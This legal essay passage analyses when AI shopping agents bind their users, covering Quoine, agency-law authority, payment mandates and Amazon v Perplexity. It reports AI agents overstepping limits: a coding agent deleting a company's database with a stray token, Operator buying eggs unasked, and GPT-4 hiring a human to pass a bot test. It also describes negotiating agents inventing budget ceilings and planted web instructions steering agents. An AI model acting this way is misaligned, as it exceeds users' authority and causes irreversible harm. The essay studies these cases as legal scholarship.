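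Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine undo the trades. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them, and had good evidence in an email B2C2 sent Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He would have granted relief only in equity, so that a court could protect any innocent person who had since bought the bitcoin. The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen thought afterwards, and that traders who let algorithms make their contracts had chosen to give up a final check of the terms.

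Mance's test would work better for AI agents. Low and Mik, who criticised the trial decision, had called it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know of a mistake that had not yet happened. The majority answered that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake. That reasoning works for Boonen, who chose a particular number. But no engineer chooses the price at which a language model will buy a trip, so there would be no such decision for a court to examine. The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled only on deterministic programs, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop for AI that might have "a mind of its own". UNCITRAL considered drafting a rule on how to determine a user's state of mind but left the question to judges.

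Mance's approach could leave sellers less sure that an unusual order was final, and a court would have to decide how unusual an order must be to justify undoing the contract. The approach may also be unavailable in England, because the majority thought the English authorities were, on balance, against any equitable power to undo a contract for one party's mistake.

### Why the trip buyer owes $3,400

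On the tool account, the trip buyer owes the seller the full price, because the AI agent's order counts as the buyer's own and none of the rules on mistake helps the buyer. Article 8 does not apply because the seller had no reason to know about the limit. Section 153 does not apply either, because charging the normal price of $3,400 is not unconscionable. The Quoine majority would find no sign that anyone had programmed the seller's website to exploit mistakes, and Mance's reasonable trader would see an ordinary sale.

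The buyer could distinguish part of *Quoine*, because everyone in that case accepted that the trading programs had worked as intended, while this AI agent had not. The buyer's belief that the agent would spend at most $2,000 therefore looks more like a mistake about the price itself. The seller's knowledge remains a problem.

The doctrine is more useful when the error is obvious. If the AI agent had booked the same room 100 times for the same night, the hotel should have noticed. Gilbert + Tobin also describes a customer who persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to accept $1 for a new car. The customer plainly knew that the dealer would not have agreed to that price, so the dealer would have a strong defence.

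As between buyer and seller, it is probably fair that the trip buyer has to pay. The seller did nothing wrong, could not see the limit and may have turned away other customers. The buyer chose to use the system and would have kept the savings if it had found a bargain.

The commentator Oliver, whose theory Gilbert + Tobin describes, justifies the result by consent. On this theory, anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts makes an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program offers, so courts need not work out what the program intended or believed. But the trip buyer did not agree to whatever terms the program found. Lauren Scholz, a legal scholar, objects that even vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise, and an instruction not to spend more than $2,000 is a much worse basis for one. Scholz would treat algorithms as "constructive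 agents", using agency law to decide what the companies that use them owe, without making the algorithms persons.

Oliver's theory is more convincing as an account of what the seller was entitled to believe. Courts usually judge contractual intention by how it appears from the outside, and the seller received what looked like a normal order. That justifies protecting the seller, but not leaving the whole loss with the buyer. Unlike a carpenter, who can inspect a hammer before using it, the trip buyer could not inspect the AI agent or repair whatever made it overspend. The provider was much better placed to do both.

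The tool account does not give the buyer a claim against the provider. UNCITRAL expressly left the relationship between buyer and provider to other law. The buyer might have a claim under the service contract or, if the law treats the software as a product, under product liability law. The provider account would add a claim against the provider for breaching an agent's duties.

### The provider as the user's legal agent

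Stern and Greenwood tell companies that an AI agent cannot be a legal agent, but that a company operating one for its customers might be the customers' legal agent. A provider is a legal person, can owe duties and usually has money. To decide whether an agency relationship exists, a court would consider how the customer set up and used the system and what terms the customer accepted.

The first requirement is assent. Seng and Tan objected that a developer should not become the user's agent simply by writing software. Their objection is right about a company that sells an accounting program, which has not agreed to do its customers' accounts. It is less persuasive about a company that runs the AI agent on its own servers, stores the customer's card details and sends orders to sellers, which looks more like a travel agency. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a version of this arrangement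 at Amazon, whose "Buy For Me" feature sends customers' payment and address details to other merchants so that customers can buy those merchants' goods through Amazon.

The provider can assent by offering the service and letting its software accept tasks, even though nobody there reads the user's instructions. Online shops accept most orders without anyone reading them, and section 14 of the Uniform Act allows an individual to make a contract with a company's electronic agent. The provider account therefore depends on the idea that software is a tool, but treats it as the provider's tool. UNCITRAL allows for this by noting that the person using a system may be using it on someone else's behalf. The factors it lists for identifying that person conflict here, since the provider controls most of the system's operating parameters while the user benefits from the purchase.

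This also makes the rule on individuals' errors more relevant. Suppose the user types $20,000 instead of $2,000 into the provider's app. On the provider account, the user has made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent. If the app gave no opportunity to correct the error, the user might be able to avoid the instruction as against the provider. It is doubtful that the user could also avoid the purchase, because the seller was not involved in that exchange.

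Control is easier to show, since the user can redirect or stop the task until the AI agent pays. The user can't change the underlying model or override the provider's safety rules, but clients don't control everything their lawyers do either. The case for treating the provider as the user's agent is weaker if the provider restricts the task for its own purposes. If a user asks for the cheapest trip and the system searches only sellers that have signed up with the provider, the provider is acting more like a shop displaying its own selection.

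The duty of loyalty would change the provider's position most. The rule against secret commissions would cover payments from sellers, and the provider could not secretly favour its own goods. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that such conduct may already violate antitrust and consumer protection law. Agency law would also let the user claim the provider's profit from it.

Providers could use these conflicts to argue that they never became agents. If a company openly earns money from sellers, its users may have no reason to expect loyalty. This argument is reasonable for a marketplace that clearly labels sponsored results, but weak for a company that advertises a personal assistant and hides sellers' payments.

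Some providers may want to be their users' agents. Stern and Greenwood found terms of service that already declare an agency relationship, and they think accepting some fiduciary duties could win customers' trust. Other providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors, but they could still be agents. Estate agents, for example, are often independent contractors who act as agents for their clients. A provider could also pay another company to act as the agent, much as some payment companies become the "merchant of record" and accept part of the liability for other businesses' sales.

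### What providers' terms say

Providers generally try to put responsibility on the user. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, a change that OpenAI made on 30 September 2026 requires users of its personal agents, called Dots, to give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what the agents do. It also makes users liable for transactions the agents make on their behalf. OpenAI's service terms of May 2026, as quoted by ConductAtlas, make users "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps".

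Others who build on AI companies' products face similar terms. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, people who build custom versions of ChatGPT are responsible for ensuring that the outside services they connect comply with OpenAI's rules for developers. Stern and Greenwood found that many companies supplying language models put much of the liability on the businesses that build AI agents with them. Some of these contracts require the business to cover the supplier's losses, without limit for certain claims, while the supplier makes no matching promise. Such a business has a strong reason to pass as much liability as it can to its users.

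The clause on Dots would not clearly defeat the trip buyer's claim. The buyer gave a clear instruction and set a limit, and the system ignored both. Being liable for the transaction means the buyer has to pay the seller, which the tool account already requires. Whether the buyer can then recover the excess from the provider is a separate question. A provider that wants to prevent that recovery needs a disclaimer that covers it, and courts often read unclear terms against the company that wrote them.

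Even a clear disclaimer might fail. The Future of Privacy Forum reports the suggestion that terms placing all responsibility on users could be unconscionable. American courts are usually reluctant to strike out terms on this ground, and a customer who could have chosen another service would have a harder case. The argument is strongest against a clause that excuses the provider even when its system disobeys an express spending limit. Such a clause would make the limit nearly worthless, though the limit may be why the user trusted the service with a credit card. Consumers in the European Union and the United Kingdom have a more direct argument, because legislation there makes a standard term unenforceable against them if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to their detriment.

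Stern and Greenwood add that providers cannot contract out of the Uniform Act's rule on individuals' errors. That is correct, but the rule protects users less than Stern and Greenwood suggest if it covers only users' own errors. The duty of loyalty may protect users better against disclaimers. If the provider is an agent, a general clause in its terms should not excuse a secret commission, because the user has to learn the relevant facts before agreeing to the commission.

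A confirmation screen would protect the provider better than most disclaimers. If the screen shows $3,400 and the user approves it, the user can no longer claim that the price was unauthorised. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, providers already use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size, and many of their systems still do not operate fully independently. Stern and Greenwood go further, saying that a customer who could have corrected an error but did not has arguably adopted the purchase. That is doubtful if the only opportunity was a ten-minute alert at three in the morning. Frequent confirmations also make an AI agent much less convenient, so providers have a commercial reason to ask for fewer.

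### The same facts under each account

| Facts | Tool account | Provider account |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent ignores a $2,000 limit and buys a $3,400 trip from an unsuspecting seller. | The user owes the seller $3,400. Any claim against the provider depends on the service contract and other law. | The provider has disobeyed an instruction and may owe the user compensation. Whether the user owes the seller depends on the provider's authority. |
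| The user types $20,000 instead of $2,000, and the AI agent buys the same trip. | The user owes the seller $3,400. | The user owes the seller $3,400. The provider followed its instructions, so the user has a claim against it only if its app was at fault. |
| The AI agent stays within the limit but chooses a hotel that secretly pays the provider. | The provider owes no duty of loyalty, though it may have broken consumer protection law. | The user can claim the secret payment from the provider. |
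| The AI agent books one room 100 times for the same night. | The user can probably escape the extra bookings through the law of mistake. | The user can probably escape them, because the hotel also had reason to doubt the provider's authority. |
| The user downloads a model and runs it at home, and it overspends. | The user owes the seller. | No company is acting for the user, so the account does not apply. |

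The two accounts also treat the seller differently. If the system is the user's tool, it has no authority to exceed, so the $2,000 limit is irrelevant to a seller who did not know about it. If the provider is the user's agent, its authority is limited, which may give the user a defence against the seller. If that defence succeeds, the seller can still sue the provider for claiming authority it did not have. The provider has money to pay damages, whereas software treated as an agent would not.

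American statutes favour the tool account when the seller sues the user, because their drafters wanted people to be able to rely on automated orders. Those statutes contain little about what the provider owes the user. A court could therefore hold the user to the purchase and still hold the company that runs the shopping service liable, as the user's agent, for ignoring the limit. The seller would keep the $3,400, and the provider would have to compensate the user for the overspend. For a hosted service that takes instructions and places orders itself, this is better than leaving the loss with the user or making an innocent seller recover it from the provider.

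## What authority a user gives an AI agent, and how it is exceeded

To decide any claim the trip buyer brings against the provider, a court will have to compare what the system did with what the buyer allowed. Agency law makes that comparison using the concept of actual authority. Software that is not a legal agent has no authority in the strict sense, and on the provider account the authority belongs to the company, but the rules on authority still help interpret a user's instructions. The $2,000 limit is unusually easy to interpret because most instructions are much vaguer.

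### Express and implied authority

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done. The belief must fit what the principal has communicated to the agent, in words or by conduct. An instruction to buy a particular ticket gives express authority to buy it.

Few principals spell out every step, so section 2.02 adds implied authority. As quoted by Open Casebook, a free library of law-school texts, this authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone asked to repair a car's brakes doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but the request does not authorise them to develop a new kind of brake. Ordering parts is probably authorised if the repair needs them, unless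 they cost more than the car is worth.

Riedl and Desai use the example of a principal who wants a document sent by overnight mail, to arrive by 10 a.m., for at most $100. The principal hasn't chosen a courier, so the agent can choose one. If UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75, an agent worried about recent postal delays can reasonably pay the extra $20. An agent who spends $150 exceeds the limit and may have to pay the $50 difference.

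Implied authority can also cover accepting a seller's terms. In *Dye v. Tamko Building Products* (2018), homeowners had hired roofers, who ordered, opened and installed shingles with contract terms printed on the packaging. The court held that those terms bound the homeowners, and the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) notes that the court drew on section 2.02. An AI agent that ticks "I agree" on a booking page does much the same as the roofers, and a user who asks for a trip should expect it to accept ordinary cancellation terms. Ticking a box that also enrols the user in a $30-a-month travel club is different, because booking a hotel doesn't require joining a club.

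The agent's belief has to be reasonable when the agent acts, which may be long after the principal gave the instruction. Under section 3.09, authority ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If a user asks on Monday for a beach hotel and a hurricane closes the beach on Wednesday, an assistant that books the hotel on Thursday probably has no authority, even though nobody has withdrawn the instruction. The principal can also revoke authority directly, but under section 3.10 the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. For a hosted AI agent, a court could sensibly find that the provider has notice when the user presses the stop button, even if the software takes another minute to stop.

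These rules assume that the agent has beliefs, and Kolt describes determining what an AI agent "believes" as difficult and controversial. A court could avoid most of the difficulty by asking what a reasonable human assistant would have concluded from the same instructions and information. But this would leave out the agent's actual belief, which is also part of the test. A human clerk who privately knows that the boss would object to a purchase has no authority to make it, even if the boss's words seem to allow it. Records of an AI system's reasoning might show similar knowledge, but Kolt notes that scientists still cannot reliably tell what these systems know or whether they report it accurately. If the system wrote that the user would object, that record should therefore count against the provider, but the absence of such a statement proves little.

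### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

The instruction in Kolt's example, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, comes from a test of machine ability that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023, with a few months to complete it. As a grant of authority, the instruction sets a sum of money, a kind of business, a rough deadline and a goal. It doesn't specify the platform, products, customers or marketing.

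The instruction clearly gives the system implied authority to open a seller's account, buy stock and pay for delivery, because it cannot sell anything without doing so. Its authority to advertise is almost as clear. Other acts are clearly outside the instruction. If the stock doesn't sell, the system may not borrow another $50,000 in the user's name, because the user set the stake at $100,000. It may not bet the money on currency markets either, even if it calculates that this would give a better chance of reaching $1 million, because the user chose retail. It also may not write fake reviews, because an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, and an ambitious target doesn't imply permission to defraud customers.

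The difficult cases involve risk. Suppose the system spends the whole $100,000 on one shipment of garden lights, and the lights don't sell. A tenfold return in a few months is nearly impossible without large risks, so a reasonable assistant could infer that this user had accepted them, even though a cautious shopkeeper would never make such a purchase. The purchase may therefore have been within the system's authority, despite losing all the user's money. A three-year warehouse lease would be harder to defend, because it commits the user for far longer than a few months.

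A reasonable misreading can therefore stay within actual authority. The Restatement's commentary on section 2.02 accepts that an agent may read an instruction from a different perspective than the principal's, but requires the agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants. The principal could have chosen clearer words, so this is less harsh than it seems. Principals sometimes leave instructions vague on purpose, because the agent knows more about the work or nobody can foresee what will come up. But an agent may not use the vagueness for its own benefit. If the provider sells garden lights, the purchase looks much less like a reasonable reading of the user's wishes.

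The system must also respect preferences that cost the user money, and the user does not have to justify them. If the user adds "no leather goods" and the system finds that leather bags would sell best, it may report this but may not buy them.

### Asking when in doubt

An agent who cannot tell what the principal wants may have a duty to ask. The law doesn't require the agent to ask about every uncertainty, because an agent who did would save the principal no time. Roughly, asking is worthwhile when the expected cost of a mistake outweighs the inconvenience of a question. If there is a 5% chance that the user would refuse a non-refundable $2,000 booking, going ahead without asking has an expected cost of up to $100 (0.05 × $2,000), which far outweighs the inconvenience of reading one message. A 5% chance of choosing the wrong $4 packet of coffee has an expected cost of 20 cents, and most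 people would rather not be asked about it.

No court applies this formula, but it shows why asking matters most before large or irreversible acts. Leaving the decision to the system is a weakness because the system has to estimate the 5% itself, and one that is confidently wrong about the user's wishes will not ask. Kolt therefore mentions research on "humble" AI agents, which engineers would train to remain uncertain about what their users want. Such an agent treats a user's answer as evidence about the goal, so it has a reason to ask before it acts.

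An agent has a duty to keep the principal informed as well as a duty to ask. In Kolt's example, a system that had lost $60,000 by the end of the first month should report the loss, even though the user never asked for monthly accounts. The user could then stop the project while $40,000 remained.

AI companies have written similar rules for their models. In September 2025, OpenAI added a rule on acting within an agreed scope of autonomy to its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. The scope can cover which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects (including spending) are acceptable, and when the model should stop for approval. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists the standards of a good professional, which include staying within what the model has been asked and authorised to do. It also calls for particular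 caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

A system's authority over a user's affairs has to come from the user, so a provider cannot create or enlarge it by publishing a permissive rule in these documents. The documents may still matter in court as evidence of what the provider considered achievable and what its customers could reasonably expect. A company that tells the public its model pauses before destructive actions will struggle to argue that a user should have expected the model to delete files without asking.

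### What a password or payment card permits

A user who connects a payment card to an AI agent gives it the technical ability to spend up to the card's limit, but the authority the user grants is usually much narrower. Kolt quotes the fiduciary-law scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that a fiduciary may use a power for a narrower range of purposes than the fiduciary is able to. A house-sitter with a key can open the front door at any hour, but may not use the key to hold a party.

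Technical permission is some evidence of authority. Under the Restatement's commentary, agents should consider the situation in which the principal has placed them, as well as the principal's words. A user who stores a card in a shopping assistant and asks it to reorder printer ink has probably authorised it to pay for the ink with that card, but the stored card doesn't show that the assistant may also buy a new printer.

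The user can reduce the gap between ability and authority by limiting what the system can do. If the trip buyer had given the AI agent a prepaid card holding $2,000, the $3,400 purchase would have failed. Desai and Riedl favour this kind of control. It works well for prices but poorly for most other things a user cares about. A card issuer can't tell, for example, that the traveller has a bad knee and the hotel has no lift.

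Signed payment mandates are meant to transmit the user's limits along with the payment. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which uses such mandates, in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations. A user who is present signs a "cart mandate" for particular items at a particular price. When the user will be away, an "intent mandate" records the conditions under which the AI agent may buy, such as a maximum price. A separate payment mandate indicates to the card network that an AI agent was involved. The digital signatures make it possible to check later that nobody has altered the terms.

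If the trip buyer had signed an intent mandate with a $2,000 maximum, it would be much easier to prove what the buyer authorised. A seller who received the mandate would also find it hard to deny knowing about the limit, which may affect whether the contract binds the buyer. But the mandate records only the conditions someone put into it. If the user tells the AI agent "nothing near the airport" and the software leaves this out of the mandate, the instruction still limits the agent's authority, but a seller reading the mandate would not know about it. A signature is also weaker evidence of what the user authorised if the AI agent drafted the mandate and the user approved it without reading it.

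### Passing the work to other systems

An AI agent might hand part of a task to another system. In agency law, an agent generally may not appoint a subagent, meaning someone who does part of the agent's work for the principal. This is because a principal who trusts one person has not necessarily agreed to trust whomever that person picks. Section 3.15 allows the appointment only if the agent has actual or apparent authority to make it. That authority exists if the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal has communicated, that the principal consents. It can also arise in an emergency, if the agent cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests.

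AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create other agents to help with its tasks. Kolt asks whether such a system may also hire people. The question is practical, because researchers testing OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023 used the model to recruit a human worker to solve an online test designed to keep out bots.

A court should treat delegation within one company differently from delegation to another. If a provider runs five copies of its own model, one searching for flights and another checking hotels, the user is still dealing with one company. The copies are closer to several browser windows than to subagents. Sending the task and the user's passport details to another company's system is more serious, because the user chose the first company and may never have heard of the second. On the provider account, the first company would need authority to bring in the second and would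 be responsible to the user for what the second did.

A user's limits can also get lost when one AI system passes instructions to another. Suppose the user's AI agent has the $2,000 maximum in its instructions but tells a booking system only to find "a nice week in Lisbon". The booking system pays $3,400. It has followed the instructions it received, but the purchase exceeds what the user allowed. Under Section 3.15, the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, so the AI agent's provider can't defend itself by arguing that another company's software made the purchase.

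The opposite problem arises when a system invents an approval. If the user's AI agent tells the booking system that $3,400 is fine, the user still hasn't approved it, because an agent can't give a subagent more authority than it has itself. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution says that if another AI system relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved, and check it before doing anything consequential.

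### Why the website owner's consent is separate

Users can authorise an AI agent to act for them, but they cannot grant permission that is someone else's to give. A customer may send a friend to collect a parcel, but the shop can still refuse to let the friend into its storeroom. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in a dispute over the online version of this problem since November 2025.

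Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Comet did neither. It tried to block the assistant, demanded in a letter that Perplexity stop, and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

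*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was a helpful precedent for Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke another company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company. If the company continues after receiving a demand to stop, it is accessing the platform without authorisation.

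On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the software works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

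The assistant could not be the one gaining access either, because the hacking statute applies to persons. The judges wrote that "however advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation might make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity.

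The court kept the user's permission separate from Amazon's and changed the answer to whose access Amazon had to authorise. It did not decide that a user's permission is enough, though it may seem to have. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. An AI agent could therefore follow its user's instructions and still put the user in breach of a contract with Amazon. A user who asks for a phone charger has probably not authorised the assistant to risk their Amazon account, so an assistant that knows about the ban should at least mention it.

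The ruling is also narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists claims that remain possible, including interference with Amazon's property or its contracts. The law firm advises companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their tools use. Many AI agents make such connections because they run in a browser on the provider's servers. These agents therefore fit the provider account best and are the least likely to benefit from this decision.

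Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at what each provider does. He thinks a provider that does enough will become the legally relevant actor. Nobody yet knows how much is enough. Goldman also asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. A retailer would probably not sue its own customers over a purchase as small as a phone charger, but it could easily close their accounts.

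Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). By 21 September Amazon had filed an amended complaint and blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, from its store. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's accusation that something Perplexity told the appeals court is inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. If Amazon can show that those servers connected directly to its own, the August decision will be much less useful to Perplexity.

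### Four ways to exceed authority

An AI agent can exceed its authority by misreading an instruction, by wrongly inferring what the task requires, by overreaching in pursuit of the goal, or by following someone other than the user. Real incidents often combine these, but distinguishing them helps identify what went wrong and who could have prevented it.

A system may **misread the user's instructions**, for example by taking a price in Canadian dollars as American or "next Friday" as this Friday. Whether this exceeds its authority depends on how reasonable the mistake was. People also disagree about what "next Friday" means, so an assistant who picks the wrong day may still have had authority to make the booking. There is no comparable excuse for reading $2,000 as $20,000. Price limits are among the easiest instructions to test, and the phone-shopping study described earlier suggests that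 breaches are fairly common, but its results don't show how many of the overspends came from misreading the limit and how many from ignoring it.

An AI agent can understand the words of a request but exceed its authority by wrongly inferring what the user wants. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including taxes and fees. It did not ask Fowler to confirm the purchase, which OpenAI said it should have done.

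Riedl and Desai use the eggs to show how hard it can be to determine implied authority. Bird flu had made eggs expensive, and an assistant sent out for groceries would have to weigh the high price against coming home without a staple food. That reasoning fits a shopper with a grocery list, but it doesn't justify Operator's purchase, because Fowler had not asked for groceries and would have lost nothing by seeing the price first. Buying the eggs was neither necessary for nor incidental to the task of finding them.

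An AI agent can overreach by pursuing roughly what the user wants through means the user would not accept. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain imagines an AI agent that phones in a bomb threat after a student asks it for help with a boring class. Riedl and Desai reply that companies already train their models to refuse such harmful acts, which makes it increasingly unlikely that an AI agent will carry out an obviously harmful plan for a well-meaning user.

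Their argument works for bomb threats, which look harmful in almost any context, but it is less reassuring about acts that are sometimes routine. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, reported that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's main database and its backups. According to Crane, Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude, was doing routine work on a test version of the software when it ran into a credentials problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The company had created that token to manage web addresses.

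Programmers delete storage volumes every day, so a model can't simply refuse to do it. The system apparently assumed, wrongly, that the deletion would affect only the test version. But it would have exceeded its authority even if that assumption had been right, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. A token left in a file for another purpose made the deletion possible but didn't authorize it. A human contractor who found a master key in a drawer and used it to clear out a room would also exceed their authority, even if they honestly believed the room was empty.

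The PocketOS case also shows that a system can exceed its authority despite good intentions, if it can have any. Crane did not describe a system pursuing its own interests. Kolt argues that human agents mostly cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it through incompetence. Overreach doesn't fit neatly into either category. The coding tool was competent enough to find and use the token, and it was trying to finish its assigned job, but it lacked an ordinary employee's sense that some problems are a reason to stop and ask.

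Outsiders can manipulate an AI agent because it reads web pages, emails and documents that other people have written, and may treat text in them as an instruction. A hotel's page could contain a line telling visiting AI agents to choose the most expensive room, which a human assistant would probably dismiss. Under section 8.09, an agent takes instructions from the principal and from people the principal has designated. The hotel is neither, so its line gives the AI agent no authority.

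The AI agent needs information from outsiders, so it can't ignore everything they write. If the hotel's page warns that the cheap rooms are next to a building site, the AI agent should take that into account, and might reasonably choose a better room within the user's budget, because the warning may change what the user would want. It should disregard a bare command to buy the expensive room. A dishonest seller can exploit this by inventing the building site. The AI agent may then have had authority to book the better room, because it reasonably believed the user would want it, and the user's complaint would be against the seller for lying.

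Outsiders can also talk a system into bad decisions that it has authority to make. Desai and Riedl mention an experiment in which Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop. Customers persuaded it to sell goods at a loss, and it turned down an offer that would have brought a large profit. If the shop's owner has let the system set prices, selling at a loss is poor work but within its authority. The same sale would exceed its authority if the owner had told it never to sell below cost.

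## Whether the user is bound by a contract the AI agent had no authority to make

A shop owner whose AI agent sells stock below cost, against instructions, may still have to honour the sales. The instruction is a matter between the owner and the agent, and the customers usually know nothing about it. Agency law has several rules that can hold a principal to a contract the agent made, and a court would normally go through them in this order:

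1. Actual authority: the agent reasonably believed that the principal wanted the contract.
2. Apparent authority: the principal's own conduct led the third party to believe that the agent had authority.
3. Estoppel, or a related rule for hidden principals: the principal caused or tolerated a false impression that cost the third party something, or kept both their existence and the agent's limits secret.
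4. Ratification: the principal accepted the contract afterwards.

The third party needs only one of these. If none applies, the contract does not bind the principal, and the third party has to seek a remedy from the agent instead.

The rules fit best if the provider is the user's legal agent and acts through its software. If a court treats the system as the user's tool, the electronic-transactions statutes usually make the order the user's own, and the court may never consider whether the system had authority. Lawyers nevertheless expect courts to use the agency tests. In June 2026 the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit applied them to AI agents and wrote that questions about when a shopper's AI agent binds the shopper have "no settled answers yet".

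The agent clearly had no actual authority to book the $3,400 trip. The user set a limit of $2,000, so nobody could reasonably believe that the user wanted to spend $1,400 more. A looser instruction, such as "about $2,000, but I have to be there by Friday", might have authorized a $2,300 trip.

### Apparent authority

Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, an agent has apparent authority if the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. The American lawyer Garrett Ham points out that the third party does not have to show that it lost anything by relying on the appearance. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority*, part of a collection of principles of international commercial law, also recognizes apparent authority, as the exception to the rule that a principal is not bound when an agent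 exceeds its authority.

An agent cannot create apparent authority by claiming to have it. If a stranger phones a hotel and says, "I'm booking for Maria Lopez", the hotel's belief that the caller may act for Lopez comes from the caller, not from Lopez. Likewise, an AI agent's message that it may spend up to $5,000 does not by itself create apparent authority.

Suppose, though, that the trip buyer had linked the AI agent to an account with the travel site and stored a card there for it to use. The site can see that the buyer chose this agent to make bookings. Since $3,400 is an ordinary price for a trip, the site has no reason to suspect a limit, and the contract probably binds the buyer despite the secret $2,000 limit. Thomson Geer's *Agency reimagined* (2026) gives the same rule for Australia, where internal limits on authority are irrelevant unless someone has told the third party about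 them.

Past dealings can strengthen the seller's case. According to the Restatement's commentary, quoted in DeMott's *Ratification*, a principal's inaction can create apparent authority if it gives a third party reason to think that the principal accepts what the agent is doing. A user who has let an AI agent overspend on three earlier trips, and paid each time without complaint, will find it harder to object to the fourth.

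Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has authority. If the user deletes the AI agent's app on Monday but leaves it linked to the travel account, a booking the agent had scheduled for Tuesday may still bind the user. It is safer to remove the link at the seller's end too.

The result changes if the AI agent discloses its limit. A seller that receives a signed mandate with a $2,000 maximum and then an order for $3,400 can't reasonably believe that the user authorised the order. This is probably true even if none of the seller's staff read the mandate, because a business that accepts machine-readable limits should have its systems check them. If the AI agent adds that the user has approved the higher price, the seller has no evidence beyond the agent's own statement and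 should ask the user. A valid login is also poor evidence of authority, because it shows only technical permission, which Blycha and colleagues distinguish from legal authority.

Broad instructions favour the third party. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that a principal who tells a system to "negotiate the best available terms" bears the risk of how it negotiates, just as with a human negotiator. They ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, each between two AI agents without contract templates. The agents produced terms that were not in their instructions and invented budget ceilings to get a better price. A company that uses such a system can't plausibly be surprised by an unusual clause.

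Another argument for binding the user is that the user, as principal, usually understands the system better than the other party does. This is convincing for a business that has configured and tested a purchasing system, but weaker for a consumer who recently downloaded a shopping app and is dealing with a hotel chain that employs its own engineers. Even so, the consumer chose the app, and the hotel chain had no part in that choice.

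### Whether software can appear to have authority

Section 2.03 covers "an agent or other actor", so someone who is not an agent can still have apparent authority, such as a former employee who keeps the company van and goes on taking orders. DeMott would extend the idea to a "non-person tool" that a business holds out in its dealings with others. As Mik reports, apparent authority could supply "anchor points for liability" there. A customer who reasonably relied on the tool would have the same protection as a customer of a human agent. The business could not escape liability by proving that it had never instructed the tool to make the offer, because customers cannot see those instructions.

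Mik replies that apparent authority depends on the customer seeing two parties, a principal and someone acting for it. A person using a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks only of Amazon. If customers don't see the software as separate from the company, they have no belief about its authority that the law could protect. Mik adds that the doctrine would be even harder to apply if the software worked in the background, unseen by the customer, or if two AI agents dealt with each other.

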